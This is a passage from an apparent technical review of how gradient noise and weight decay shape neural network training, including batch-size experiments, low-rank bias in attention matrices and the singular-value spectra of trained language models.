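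Comparing runs at equal steps favors large batches, because a batch of 512 uses eight times as much data per step as a batch of 64. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the ResNet-18 results against the number of images instead, smaller batches did better with both fresh and repeated data. They attribute this to computation, because smaller batches allow more steps for the same data. Neither comparison shows whether noise leads the network to learn a different function, so they also changed the batch size during training.

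### Switching the batch size during training

They trained GPT-2-small on C4 with batches of 64 sequences for 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, and then switched to batches of 512 without changing the learning rate. The loss dropped sharply and then followed almost the same curve as in a model trained with batches of 512 from the start, but shifted in time because the noisier small-batch phase had made less progress per step. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, the loss joined the large-batch curve without any shift. Switching GPT-2-small at other times gave similar results.

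The reverse switch in batch size, from 512 to 64 after 960 steps, raised the loss at once. The loss then followed a shifted copy of the small-batch curve.

Two models with the same loss can still make different predictions, so Vyas and colleagues measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities. A small-batch model that switched to large batches ended up about as far from a model trained with large batches throughout as two large-batch models with different random starting weights were from each other. A small-batch model that never switched stayed farther away. On CIFAR-5m, the result also held when all runs began from the same weights.

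These experiments also give indirect evidence about collapse. SGD cannot restore lost neurons, so if the noisy phase had removed many that the network needed, the switched model should have fallen behind the large-batch curve. It did not, so any collapse during that phase apparently did little harm. However, the test covers only part of a normal language model run. GPT-2-small had been trained on about 380 million tokens before the switch, or 3 per parameter, and with Adam, under which noise is less likely to make neurons vanish.

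### What the predictions do not show

Vyas and colleagues apply the golden path only to losses and predictions. They say a simple version for the weights is false because of permutation symmetries, dead neurons and structural differences, and leave a more careful version to future work. Noise could therefore balance layers or merge redundant neurons in single-pass training without affecting any of their measurements.

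They also prove that, for a bowl-shaped quadratic loss with noise of constant strength, the average weights follow noiseless gradient descent exactly and noise only raises the expected loss. This theorem does not cover balancing and collapse, which depend on noise whose strength changes with the weights.

A small amount of weight decay lowered the test loss in single-pass training on CIFAR-5m, so regularization can help even when a network has no repeated examples to overfit. *Power Lines* similarly found that the best accumulated decay K for language models is well above zero. The C4 experiments used no weight decay, so they do not test how noise and decay act together.

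### Training without random batches

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) removed batch noise altogether, though only with repeated data. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using all 50,000 images at every step. This worked badly with the usual settings, but a series of changes closed the gap to SGD.

| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy |
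|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| All images at every step, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training with a new learning rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer training and the limit on the gradient closed about 18 points of the 20-point gap, so most of the gap came from poor optimization. Adding simple artificial noise worked less well than these changes. Full-batch training reached 61% with additive noise and 79% with multiplicative noise.

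The runs in the table still used random crops and flips. To remove all randomness, the team generated ten altered copies of each image before training and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images.

The gradient penalty limits what we can conclude about noise from these results. It has the same form as the term that the entropic loss adds to account for finite, noisy steps, but here it is computed on small, fixed groups of images. Geiping and colleagues show that randomness is unnecessary for good accuracy, but their penalty restores part of its average effect. A network trained this way could therefore still move toward balanced layers. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD barely changed its accuracy (95.81%), as one would expect if SGD already had a similar bias.

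### A bias within one pass

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived this penalty for a single pass through the data. If SGD uses every batch once, in random order, the average of the final weights over all possible orders lies close to the path of noiseless descent on the entropic loss.

The derivation assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches in the pass is small. For CIFAR-10 with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 128, this product is about 39. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme and that terms they omit may matter at practical learning rates.

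The penalty can be compatible with the golden path. If lowering it requires a change in the function that raises the loss, the loss gradient counteracts that change. Along a parameter symmetry the loss stays constant, so even a weak penalty can move the weights if training lasts long enough. Noise could then visibly change the weights with almost no effect on the predictions.

Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, found signs that gradient noise affects the weights of a language model. They trained a Llama 3-style model with 280 million parameters on about 25 billion tokens, without repeating any batch. They varied β₂, which sets how long Adam averages squared gradients, and measured sharpness, or how much a small change to the weights can raise the loss. Raising β₂ reduced sharpness when batches were small and increased it when they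 were large, as their theory predicts.

So batch noise can affect the weights that AdamW reaches in single-pass training. This doesn't show that the model learned a simpler function, because rescaling a network can change this measure of sharpness without changing the function. But Cattaneo and Shigida cite evidence linking sharpness to how much performance a model loses when developers later fine-tune it or store its weights at lower precision.

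### Small batches in language model training

If gradient noise led language models to better solutions, small batches might keep an advantage even after the other settings were tuned. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) tested batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 on a 30-million-parameter model trained on 600 million tokens. With the learning rate and averaging constants tuned for each batch size, the smallest batches gave the lowest loss for the same amount of text.

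They trace many earlier failures of small batches to β₂, which sets how many steps Adam averages squared gradients over. If β₂ stays fixed, smaller batches make Adam average over less text. To keep the amount of text constant, β₂ must rise from 0.95 at a batch size of 512 to 0.9999 at a batch size of 1. With this change, Adam with single-sequence batches matched tuned AdamW with batches of 512 in a 124-million-parameter model. It also beat standard AdamW settings at 1.3 billion parameters, although they did not tune that baseline.

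Marek and colleagues attribute the advantage to the size and number of steps. Large batches require large steps, which rely on the slope at one point staying accurate farther away. Like the explanation in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, this one is about efficiency and does not require a preference for simpler functions.

Small batches do not always perform best, even when models are trained on the same amount of text. In *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo2 models on unrepeated C4 text, with about 20 tokens per parameter. They compared fixed batch sizes with batch sizes that grew as the weights moved away from their starting values.

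| Model size | Small batches: sequences and loss | Large batches: sequences and loss | Loss with growing batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 32: 3.461 | 512: 3.514 | 3.435 |
| 600 million | 32: 2.919 | 512: 2.871 | 2.848 |
| 1 billion | 64: 2.685 | 2,048: 2.670 | 2.633 |

In the two bigger models, training with small batches worked less well than training with large ones, despite taking 16 to 32 times as many steps. The comparison favored small batches, because the team tuned the learning rate for them and calculated the other learning rates from that one. Increasing the batch size during training worked best at every model size and took less than a tenth as many steps as small-batch training.

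This result resembles that of the batch-switch experiments, but here the runs were compared at equal amounts of text. Starting with noisy steps and reducing the noise later gave a lower loss than using large batches throughout, so the noisy phase did no lasting harm. Fazla and colleagues attribute the benefit to gradient noise increasing as the weights move away from their starting point. They measured that increase at randomly altered weights rather than along a training run, so the measurements don't show how noise changes during training.

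### Pretraining on repeated text

The golden path applies only while data remain fresh, and some developers may run short of good text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied this case by training models repeatedly on the same set of about 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay, λ = 0.1, too many passes raised the loss on new text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When λ was tuned along with the learning rate and number of passes, larger models always did better.

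The best λ was 8 to 32 times the usual value. The next table compares the K calculated from their settings with the K that the *Power Lines* law gives if every repetition counts as new text. The law comes from runs with at least 20 tokens per parameter, so applying it to the three larger models is an extrapolation.

| Parameters | Passes | Best λ | K | K from the single-pass law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
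| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 | 15 | 2.4 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 | 31 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 | 10 | 0.5 |

Training on repeated text therefore needs much more weight decay than one would predict from the number of training steps alone. The best λ fell as the amount of distinct text grew, but stayed near 0.8 when text and model size grew in proportion.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compares weight decay of λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.0 in single-pass and repeated-data training, using the same model sizes and data budgets. In single-pass training, the stronger decay raised the loss at every compute budget. With repeated data, it reduced the fitted coefficient for overfitting by about 70%.

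Decay this strong could also remove more of the network. A weight that settles near 0.1 under AdamW when λ is 0.1 would settle near 0.003 when λ is 3.2, if its gradient statistics stayed the same. Repeating data can also weaken the gradients that oppose decay, as may have happened in the CIFAR experiments on collapse. Collapse in a language model seems most likely when decay is this strong and data are repeated, but Kim and colleagues measured loss and benchmark scores, not matrix rank or vanished neurons.

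They also trained a 300-million-parameter model on the original text mixed with text that other models had generated. The best λ fell from 1.6 to 0.1, but the runs were 4 to 10 times longer. If the batch size stayed the same, K therefore fell less sharply, from 31 to about 8 in the shorter run and 19 in the longer one.

### Fine-tuning over several passes

Fine-tuning often repeats data as well, but it is usually too short for noise or decay to change the weights much. In the earlier example of 10,000 steps with η = 10⁻⁵, decay removes 1% of a weight. If noise moves a weight by about η in a random direction at each step, the total movement is about 0.001, or 5% of a weight of size 0.02. A gradient that always points the same way could move the weight by 0.1, so the fine-tuning data can change the model far more than noise does.

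Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Google's language model Gemma 3 4B for five passes on a set of mathematics problems. They could reduce Adam's batch size from 16 to 1 if they adjusted β₂. This shows that fine-tuning can tolerate very noisy gradients, but the smaller batches also meant 16 times as many steps, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of noise on what the model learned.

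## How weight decay changes the rank of attention matrices

In single-pass training, gradient noise seems to have little effect on what a language model learns, so weight decay is the more likely cause of any collapse. Attention layers are a good place to look for it because each head multiplies its query and key matrices together, and likewise its value and output matrices, and weight decay on two multiplied matrices favors a low-rank product.

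### Decay on two factors

Suppose a model depends on two matrices A and B only through W = ABᵀ. Under gradient descent, weight decay of strength λ has the same effect as adding the penalty λ/2 × (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) to the loss. Kobayashi and colleagues relate this penalty to the nuclear norm of W, the sum of its singular values.

In the two-weight network, half the sum of the squared weights is 8.5 at (4, 1) and 4 at (2, 2), while the product of the weights is 4 in both cases. Half the sum of the squares is never less than the product, and the two are the same only when the weights are equal.

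For matrices, write W = USVᵀ, where S contains the singular values and U and V contain the directions that go with them. The argument then takes three steps:

1. The sum of the singular values is the trace of S, and S = UᵀABᵀV.
2. This trace is the inner product of UᵀA and VᵀB, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most ‖A‖ × ‖B‖.
3. The product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares.

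Together these give

sum of singular values of ABᵀ ≤ ½ (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²).

The two sides are equal when AᵀA = BᵀB. Each singular value s of the product then comes from a singular value √s in both A and B, so it adds s to each squared norm and s to half their sum.

As shown earlier, every local minimum of the penalized loss meets this balance condition. Kobayashi and colleagues proved that, at any such minimum, W is also a local minimum of the original loss plus λ times the nuclear norm, among matrices whose rank is at most the head dimension. The converse also holds.

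The nuclear norm favors low rank because its slope does not shrink near zero. At a balanced minimum, increasing any nonzero singular value must reduce the original loss at the rate λ, however small that singular value is. For a single matrix W with the penalty λ/2 × ‖W‖², the required rate for a singular value s is λs, which is 100 times smaller at s = 0.01 than at s = 1. A single matrix can therefore keep small singular values that would become zero in a product.

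### A two-layer linear network

In a linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, each singular value s of the relation between inputs and outputs behaves like the single number in the earlier example. A product of two matrices learns the larger of s − λ and zero, while a single matrix learns s/(1 + λ). The table shows both for λ = 0.4.

| Singular value in the data | Learned by a single matrix | Learned by a product |
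|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 |

Kobayashi and colleagues trained the product of two 5 × 5 matrices to match a target with five nonzero singular values. As they raised the weight decay strength λ, each singular value of the product fell linearly to zero. When only three remain, the product's pseudo-rank is 0.6. A single matrix trained with weight decay keeps all five directions in their original proportions, so its pseudo-rank stays at 1.

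Decay alone does not lower the rank of either version, because it multiplies every singular value by the same factor and so leaves their proportions unchanged. The rank of the product falls because the gradient restores only the strong directions.

Weight decay takes time to shrink small singular values. In the linear network, a small singular value with signal s below λ shrinks to e^(−2K(1 − s/λ)) of its initial size, where K is the accumulated decay of the run. If s is half of λ, this factor is e^(−K), so a run with K = 0.3 would leave 74% of the singular value and a run with K = 3 would leave 5%.

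### Single matrices in deep networks

The contrast between products and single matrices is less sharp in a deep network, where each layer multiplies the output of the one before. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (Galanti et al., 2024) found that SGD with weight decay also lowers the rank of ordinary weight matrices. The effect grew with stronger decay, higher learning rates and smaller batches, disappeared without decay, and made little difference to test performance. *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks* (Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori) likewise derives a bias toward low rank at the stationary points of deep networks with L2 regularization.

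*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same trend in convolutional networks, LSTMs (an older type of language network) and transformers. Stronger decay lowered the effective rank of their weight matrices, and very strong decay shrank the matrices almost completely.

Penalizing the nuclear norm of each matrix has a much larger effect on rank than ordinary decay. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, subtracted approximately the same small amount from every singular value at each step, whereas ordinary decay multiplies them all by the same factor. In a language model with 257 million parameters, this cut the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by 1.1%.

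They also compressed models of 500 million parameters by replacing each matrix with a product of two thinner ones. Allowing a 4% increase in loss, they could shrink the model trained with their method by a factor of 1.89, compared with 1.14 for the model trained with ordinary decay. A language model can therefore work with about half its usual effective rank with only a modest increase in loss, but ordinary decay does not reduce the rank that far.

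### What is proved and what is argued for AdamW

The nuclear-norm result applies to L2 regularization. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that L2 regularization is not equivalent to weight decay in optimizers that rescale gradients, so a proof for one does not carry over to the other.

Kobayashi and colleagues proved that, under exact gradient descent, the gap between the two sides of the inequality closes exponentially as long as the weights stay bounded. Their upper bound on the gap is proportional to the square root of the imbalance, so the bound shrinks roughly as e^(−K). The bias toward low rank can therefore begin long before training converges. Their result is weaker with momentum and noise, because the imbalance then falls exponentially only until it reaches a floor that depends on both.

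For AdamW they give an argument about where training would end if it converged completely. Each weight w would then satisfy

λw = −g / (|g| + ε),

where g is its gradient and ε is Adam's stabilizing constant. If λ|w| is much smaller than 1, g has to be much smaller than ε, and the equation becomes g ≈ −ελw. This is the condition for a minimum under L2 regularization of strength ελ. With λ = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁸, that strength is one billionth. In the linear network above, it would remove only singular values smaller than a billionth.

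*Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proved a related result for training on all the data at every step. If AdamW converges and its learning rate does not fall too quickly, it reaches a stationary point of the original loss under the constraint that no weight exceeds 1/λ in magnitude. Limiting individual weights does not favor low rank, because a matrix can have full rank even if all its entries have the same magnitude.

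Both results describe a state that language models do not reach, because their gradients keep varying from batch to batch. This noise makes weight decay more effective. As shown earlier, a weight under AdamW settles where its mean gradient equals λ times its root-mean-square gradient times the weight, which corresponds to an L2 penalty of strength λ times the root-mean-square gradient. If the root-mean-square gradient is 10⁻⁵, the penalty is 1,000 times stronger than in the noise-free calculation.

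Suppose the root-mean-square gradient is a for every weight in A and b for every weight in B. The penalty is then λ/2 × (a‖A‖² + b‖B‖²), and the same three steps show that it is at least λ√(ab) times the nuclear norm of the product. The two are equal when a × AᵀA = b × BᵀB, the balance condition derived earlier, so AdamW could leave the two matrices with different norms and still favor a low-rank product. The equivalence to a nuclear norm penalty is no longer exact when gradient sizes also differ within each matrix. Experiments are needed to determine whether AdamW lowers the rank of attention matrices.

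### Tests on small language and vision models

Kobayashi and colleagues provided the first evidence. They trained language models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, and varied the weight decay strength λ in the attention layers while keeping it fixed elsewhere. They measured the pseudo-rank of the query-key and value-output products, averaged over the heads in a layer.

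In all three layers with reported results, stronger decay gave a lower rank for both products. Even the usual λ of 0.1 reduced the rank noticeably compared with no decay. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet for 24 hours showed the same pattern across all its layers, as did the small two-layer transformer trained to recall pairs of tokens.

To see whether lower rank helped, they also varied λ separately for the attention and feed-forward weights. The table shows perplexity on test data, where lower is better. The standard errors range from less than 0.01 to 0.05.

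| Feed-forward λ | Attention λ = 0 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 12.01 | 11.98 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.01 | 11.94 | 11.95 | 11.94 | 11.89 | 11.97 |
| 0.025 | 11.89 | 11.90 | 11.90 | 11.80 | 11.92 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.71 | 11.68 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.65 | 11.62 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

Raising the feed-forward λ from 0 to 0.25 lowered perplexity by 0.36 to 0.44, depending on the attention λ. Raising the attention λ from 0 to 0.1 lowered perplexity by only 0.05 to 0.11, and raising it further to 0.25 reversed most or all of that gain. Some of these differences are close to the measurement error, but their direction is the same in every row.

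Most of the benefit of decay therefore came from the feed-forward layers, where the nuclear-norm equivalence does not apply because there is a ReLU between the two matrices. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that some reduction in attention rank is useful but too much is harmful. The table is consistent with this but does not establish it, because changing λ also affects how quickly the attention weights change.

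They also cite the nearly equal norms of paired matrices in Llama 2 as a sign that decay affected the rank of large released models. But even if decay did balance those matrices, they could still have full rank.

### Tests on models of up to 4 billion parameters

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) repeated the rank measurements on larger and more modern models. They trained models with the Llama 2 design, at 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter, and OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 20 and 140 tokens per parameter.

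Stronger decay again lowered the rank, but the default λ of 0.1 left both attention products close to full rank. In OLMo-2-1B at 20 tokens per parameter, a λ of 1.0 roughly halved the query-key rank but left the value-output rank nearly full. In the Llama 2 models, the value-output rank stayed almost constant up to a λ of 1.0. Above that, it collapsed and performance dropped sharply.

Weight decay at ten times the usual strength can remove about half the directions that determine where an attention head attends, without much damage to the model. The directions that determine what information the head passes on remain until decay is strong enough that the model begins to fail.

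### Why the two studies differ at λ = 0.1

The studies differ in several ways besides model size. The next table compares the language model of Kobayashi and colleagues with versions of OLMo-2-1B. One version is the released model, which was trained on 4 trillion tokens according to its model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B*. The released model's K is calculated assuming the same peak learning rate, batch size and schedule shape as the run with 20 tokens per parameter. For the run with 140 tokens per parameter, K is calculated assuming that the learning rate fell only during the last tenth of training.

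| Run | Tokens per parameter | Peak η | λ | K | Rank of the attention products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M model (Kobayashi and colleagues) | 80 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 5.6 | Both noticeably reduced |
| OLMo-2-1B (Han and colleagues) | 20 | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Both near full |
| OLMo-2-1B (Han and colleagues) | 20 | 0.0004 | 1.0 | 3.1 | Query-key halved, value-output near full |
| OLMo-2-1B (Han and colleagues) | 140 | 0.0004 | 0.1 | about 3.6 | Generally lower than at 20 tokens per parameter |
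| OLMo-2-1B, released model | about 2,700 | 0.0004 | 0.1 | about 40 | Both near full |

The first two rows suggest that weight decay did not have time to remove much in the OLMo run, even from directions that received no gradient. The run had a K of only 0.3 because it used fewer tokens per parameter, a lower learning rate and larger batches. Raising λ to 1.0 increased K tenfold, and the query-key rank fell.

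The released model shows that this is not the full explanation. Its K is around 40, so nothing remains of its starting weights, yet its attention products are nearly full rank. Han and colleagues conclude that longer training does not reduce the rank. Once decay has erased the starting weights, the size of each direction depends on how its gradient compares with the decay, and more training at the same λ need not change that. A λ of 0.1 seems too weak to remove most of the directions this model uses.

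The run with 140 tokens per parameter is an exception, with a lower rank than both the shorter run and the much longer one. Han and colleagues suspect the cause is its schedule, which kept the learning rate at its peak for most of training, while the other two runs lowered it gradually.

The peak learning rate η could also affect rank. The product ηλ is 0.00004 in the OLMo run with the default decay, 0.0001 in the model of Kobayashi and colleagues, and 0.0004 in the OLMo run with λ = 1.0. Query-key rank falls as ηλ rises across these models, but value-output rank does not. To study fine-tuning, Han and colleagues trained nine versions of OLMo-2-1B with three learning rates and three values of λ. Measuring the rank of those nine models would show whether λ alone or ηλ better predicts rank.

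#### How the studies count rank

Both studies measure pseudo-rank, which is a fraction of the number of singular values. For one attention head, the result depends on whether that number includes the zeros. In a model with vectors of length 2,048, a head of dimension 128 has a product with 2,048 singular values, of which at most 128 are nonzero. The same product could have a pseudo-rank of 1 if only nonzero values are counted and about 0.06 if all of them are. Neither definition specifies which count to use, so comparing each model with its own version without decay is safer than comparing values across the studies.

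The product of two random matrices of these shapes has a pseudo-rank of about 0.92 relative to the head dimension, compared with 0.77 for a random square matrix. A trained head near full rank therefore looks much like an untrained one by this measure.

#### Rotary embeddings

The model of Kobayashi and colleagues adds position information to its input, which preserves the full query-key symmetry. OLMo 2 and Llama 2 use rotary embeddings, which preserve only the scalings and rotations of coordinate pairs that Tran and colleagues identified. With rotary embeddings, the loss no longer depends only on the product of the query and key matrices, so the nuclear-norm equivalence does not hold for them.

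Decay can still favor a lower rank in these models. Let A_j and B_j be the parts of the query and key matrices that belong to coordinate pair j. Scaling one up and the other down leaves the scores unchanged, and the decay penalty is lowest when their norms are equal. It is then

λ × (‖A₁‖ ‖B₁‖ + ‖A₂‖ ‖B₂‖ + …).

This penalty acts on each pair of coordinates as the nuclear norm acts on a singular value, so L2 regularization could remove whole pairs. A head of dimension 128 has 64 pairs, and removing one would lower the rank by up to two. Counting the pairs with small norms in the models trained with λ = 1.0 would show whether the query-key rank falls this way.

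#### Normalization

OLMo 2 also normalizes its queries and keys, and according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), it normalizes the output of each attention layer before adding it to the main vector. Rescaling the query matrix, the key matrix, or all of a layer's output matrices together therefore has almost no effect on the model. L2 regularization could shrink these weights indefinitely without changing the function, so the penalized loss has no minimum, and the equivalence only describes minima.

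In such layers, decay mainly determines how fast the weights change direction. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2024) show in *Rotational Equilibrium* that decay can also make the weights rotate at a steady speed under Adam and several other optimizers. If that speed grows with √(ηλ), as it does under SGD, raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 makes the weights rotate about three times as fast. The lower query-key rank in OLMo-2-1B could result from this faster rotation rather than from a penalty on singular values.

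#### The value-output pair

The results fit the nuclear-norm explanation poorly. In the Llama 2 models, the value-output pair satisfies the explanation's assumptions much better than the query-key pair does, because rotary embeddings affect only the query-key pair. The value-output pair should therefore lose rank more readily, but it is the one that kept its rank.

In the Llama 2 models, 32 query heads share four sets of keys and values, which may keep the value-output rank high. Eight heads use each value matrix, and a direction in that matrix survives if it is useful to any of them. But OLMo-2-1B has no such sharing, and its value-output rank also stayed high.

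A more general explanation is that most value-output directions are useful. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* suggests that language models may need to memorize facts about rare words, which would make a low-rank solution impossible. Value-output directions carry the content these predictions depend on, so they may receive a steady gradient that weight decay at normal strength cannot overcome. No one appears to have tested this directly, or to have trained the same model with and without rotary embeddings and query-key normalization to see how each affects the rank.

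Neither study covers Muon, the optimizer used to train many of the newest open models. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that the large open models with published recipes since 2025 use Muon for most of their matrices, with a λ of about 0.1 and several hundred tokens per active parameter. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), Muon kept the query, key and value matrices at a higher stable rank than Adam did throughout pretraining. The default decay may therefore reduce attention rank even less in those Muon-trained models than in OLMo 2.

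### Stronger decay and later fine-tuning

Han and colleagues studied plasticity, which they define as how well a pretrained model learns new tasks. They fine-tuned each model on six sets of worked reasoning problems, five tests of language understanding and common sense, and one safety dataset. The table shows the λ that gave the lowest pretraining loss and the λ that gave the best average results on the reasoning problems after fine-tuning, with the corresponding K in brackets.

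| Model | Tokens per parameter | K at λ = 0.1 | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 design, 0.5B | 20 | 0.13 | 0.5 (0.65) | 1.0 (1.3) |
| Llama 2 design, 1B | 20 | 0.21 | 0.5 (1.0) | 1.0 (2.1) |
| Llama 2 design, 4B | 20 | 0.31 | 1.0 (3.1) | 1.0 (3.1) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 0.31 | 0.6 (1.9) | 1.0 (3.1) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 140 | about 3.6 | 0.1 (about 3.6) | 0.3 (about 11) |

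The best λ for pretraining looks high at 20 tokens per parameter because the default λ gives these runs a very small K. The *Power Lines* law gives an optimal K of 2.2 at that ratio, and the best K values in the table range from 0.65 to 3.1. At 140 tokens per parameter, the law gives 6.2, which lies between the K values for the best λ and the next λ tested. Much of the apparent benefit of stronger decay in pretraining therefore comes from compensating for low learning rates and large batches.

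In four of the five cases, the model that did best after fine-tuning had been pretrained with more weight decay than the model with the lowest pretraining loss. In the fifth, the 4-billion-parameter model, the same λ was best on both measures, but Han and colleagues tried only three values of λ. For OLMo-2-1B at 140 tokens per parameter, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss and lowered the average accuracy on general benchmarks from 61% to 60%, yet the model did better on the reasoning problems after fine-tuning. At λ = 1.0, its benchmark accuracy before fine-tuning was 56%.

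One possible reason stronger decay in pretraining improves fine-tuning results is that it leaves the weights smaller. Adam's steps do not shrink with the weights, so the same fine-tuning changes small weights proportionally more. If that were the only reason, a higher learning rate during fine-tuning should help models pretrained with less decay catch up. Han and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four versions of OLMo-2-1B with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of decay, producing 216 models. Even with the best fine-tuning settings for each version, stronger decay in pretraining gave better results.

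Lower attention rank is another possible explanation for the improvement in fine-tuning. Han and colleagues conjecture that it keeps a model from fitting noise in its pretraining text. But stronger decay also narrowed the gap between training and validation loss and made the models' internal representations easier to separate with a linear classifier. These changes occurred together, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of them caused the improvement. The value-output rank hardly changed over most of the range of decay strengths in which fine-tuning improved, so any contribution from rank would have to come mainly from queries and keys.

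A direct test would lower the rank without changing the overall weight decay. It could do this by applying the method of Andriianov and colleagues only to the query-key products. The method would have to act during pretraining, because rank is hard to reduce afterwards. When Andriianov and colleagues added their penalty while fine-tuning a pretrained 124-million-parameter model on 33 million tokens, the penalty had to be much larger to change the rank, and the loss was considerably higher at the same rank.

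The fine-tuning benefit may also depend on scale. Han and colleagues leave open whether it extends to much larger models in *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026), a later summary of their work. The λ that performed best after fine-tuning fell from 1.0 to 0.3 as training increased from 20 to 140 tokens per parameter, and they expect it may fall further in longer runs.

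## The singular values of trained weight matrices and what shapes them

Low rank could also appear outside attention products. A weight matrix's spectrum is the full list of its singular values. If the entries of a large, untrained n × n matrix are independent random numbers of typical size σ, its singular values lie between zero and 2σ√n and follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. For σ = 0.02 and n = 2,048, the upper edge is about 1.8. Singular values within this range form the bulk, and those outside it are called outliers.

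### Language models

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the spectra of three language models with this law: BERT, Pythia (410 million parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Query matrices departed from the law much more than attention-output matrices, which mostly stayed within the random range. In Pythia, a block near the output had many more large singular values than a block near the input.

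They also checked whether the outliers reflect the data by measuring how much each singular direction overlaps with the directions in which the layer's inputs vary most. In one of BERT's feed-forward matrices, the overlap exceeded 0.5 for the outliers, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance, and was much lower in the bulk.

A random-looking bulk can still contain something the model has learned. A standard result in random matrix theory is that adding a rank-one update to a random square matrix produces an outlier only if the update's singular value exceeds half the upper edge, or about 0.9 in the example above. Removing small singular values from BERT and Pythia raised their perplexity, and the damage was worse when they were removed after fine-tuning.

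Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026), in *Diffract*, studied the OLMo 2 family at larger scale. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20, 100 and 400 billion tokens, and also analyzed released models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 4 to 6 trillion tokens. Their results on how the models change over training come only from the 1-billion-parameter size.

The norms of the 1-billion-parameter models were highest at around 100 billion tokens and lower in the longer runs. At about the same point, a substantial number of matrices appeared with much lower effective rank than the rest. The spectra of individual attention heads had a smooth tail of large values after 20 billion tokens, but from 100 billion tokens they had outliers and several narrow peaks. The larger models had similarly complicated spectra at the end of training. Feed-forward matrices kept a smoother tail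 throughout.

These low-rank matrices are compatible with the nearly full attention rank that Han and colleagues found in the released 1-billion-parameter model. They averaged the pseudo-rank of attention products, whereas these outliers are individual matrices with low effective rank.

AdamW with weight decay should produce the peak in the norms even if the gradients are pure noise. The next table shows the typical size of a weight that starts at 0.02 and receives only random gradients, calculated with the learning rate, schedule and weight decay of these runs. K is the accumulated decay.

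| Training tokens | Steps | K | Size with λ = 0.1 | Size without decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 9,500 | 0.2 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| 100 billion | 48,000 | 1.0 | 0.033 | 0.059 |
| 400 billion | 191,000 | 4.2 | 0.025 | 0.11 |
| 4 trillion | 1.9 million | about 40 | 0.015 | 0.35 |

In short runs, noise makes the weights grow before decay has had much effect, while longer runs give the weights time to shrink as the learning rate falls. The calculated size and the measured norms both peak at 100 billion tokens, and without decay the calculated size would keep growing. Decay therefore probably causes the lower norms of the longer runs, but these norms don't show that the models became simpler.

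The timing of the low-rank matrices is also consistent with weight decay, because K reaches 1 at about 100 billion tokens. But it is equally consistent with slow learning, and Borodin and colleagues did not train a model without decay. Their 400-billion-token run also repeated a sample of 100 billion tokens about four times, which could have affected its spectra.

The researchers then continued training the models on mathematics, code and other specialized text. The models improved at mathematics, but their spectra barely changed. When the researchers replaced a mathematics-trained model's singular values with the ones it had before this training, its accuracy stayed the same. The model had learned by changing the singular directions of its matrices rather than the singular values. A typical run of continued training had a K of only 0.02, so weight decay had almost no time to take effect.

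### Vision models

*VeFA* (2025) reports that the weight matrices of the vision transformer in CLIP ViT-B/16 and of two language models, RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 Medium, all have full rank. More than 99% of their spectral energy lies in roughly the top two-thirds of the directions. If energy means the sum of the squared singular values, this is only modestly more concentrated than in a random square matrix, where the top 77% of directions hold the same share.

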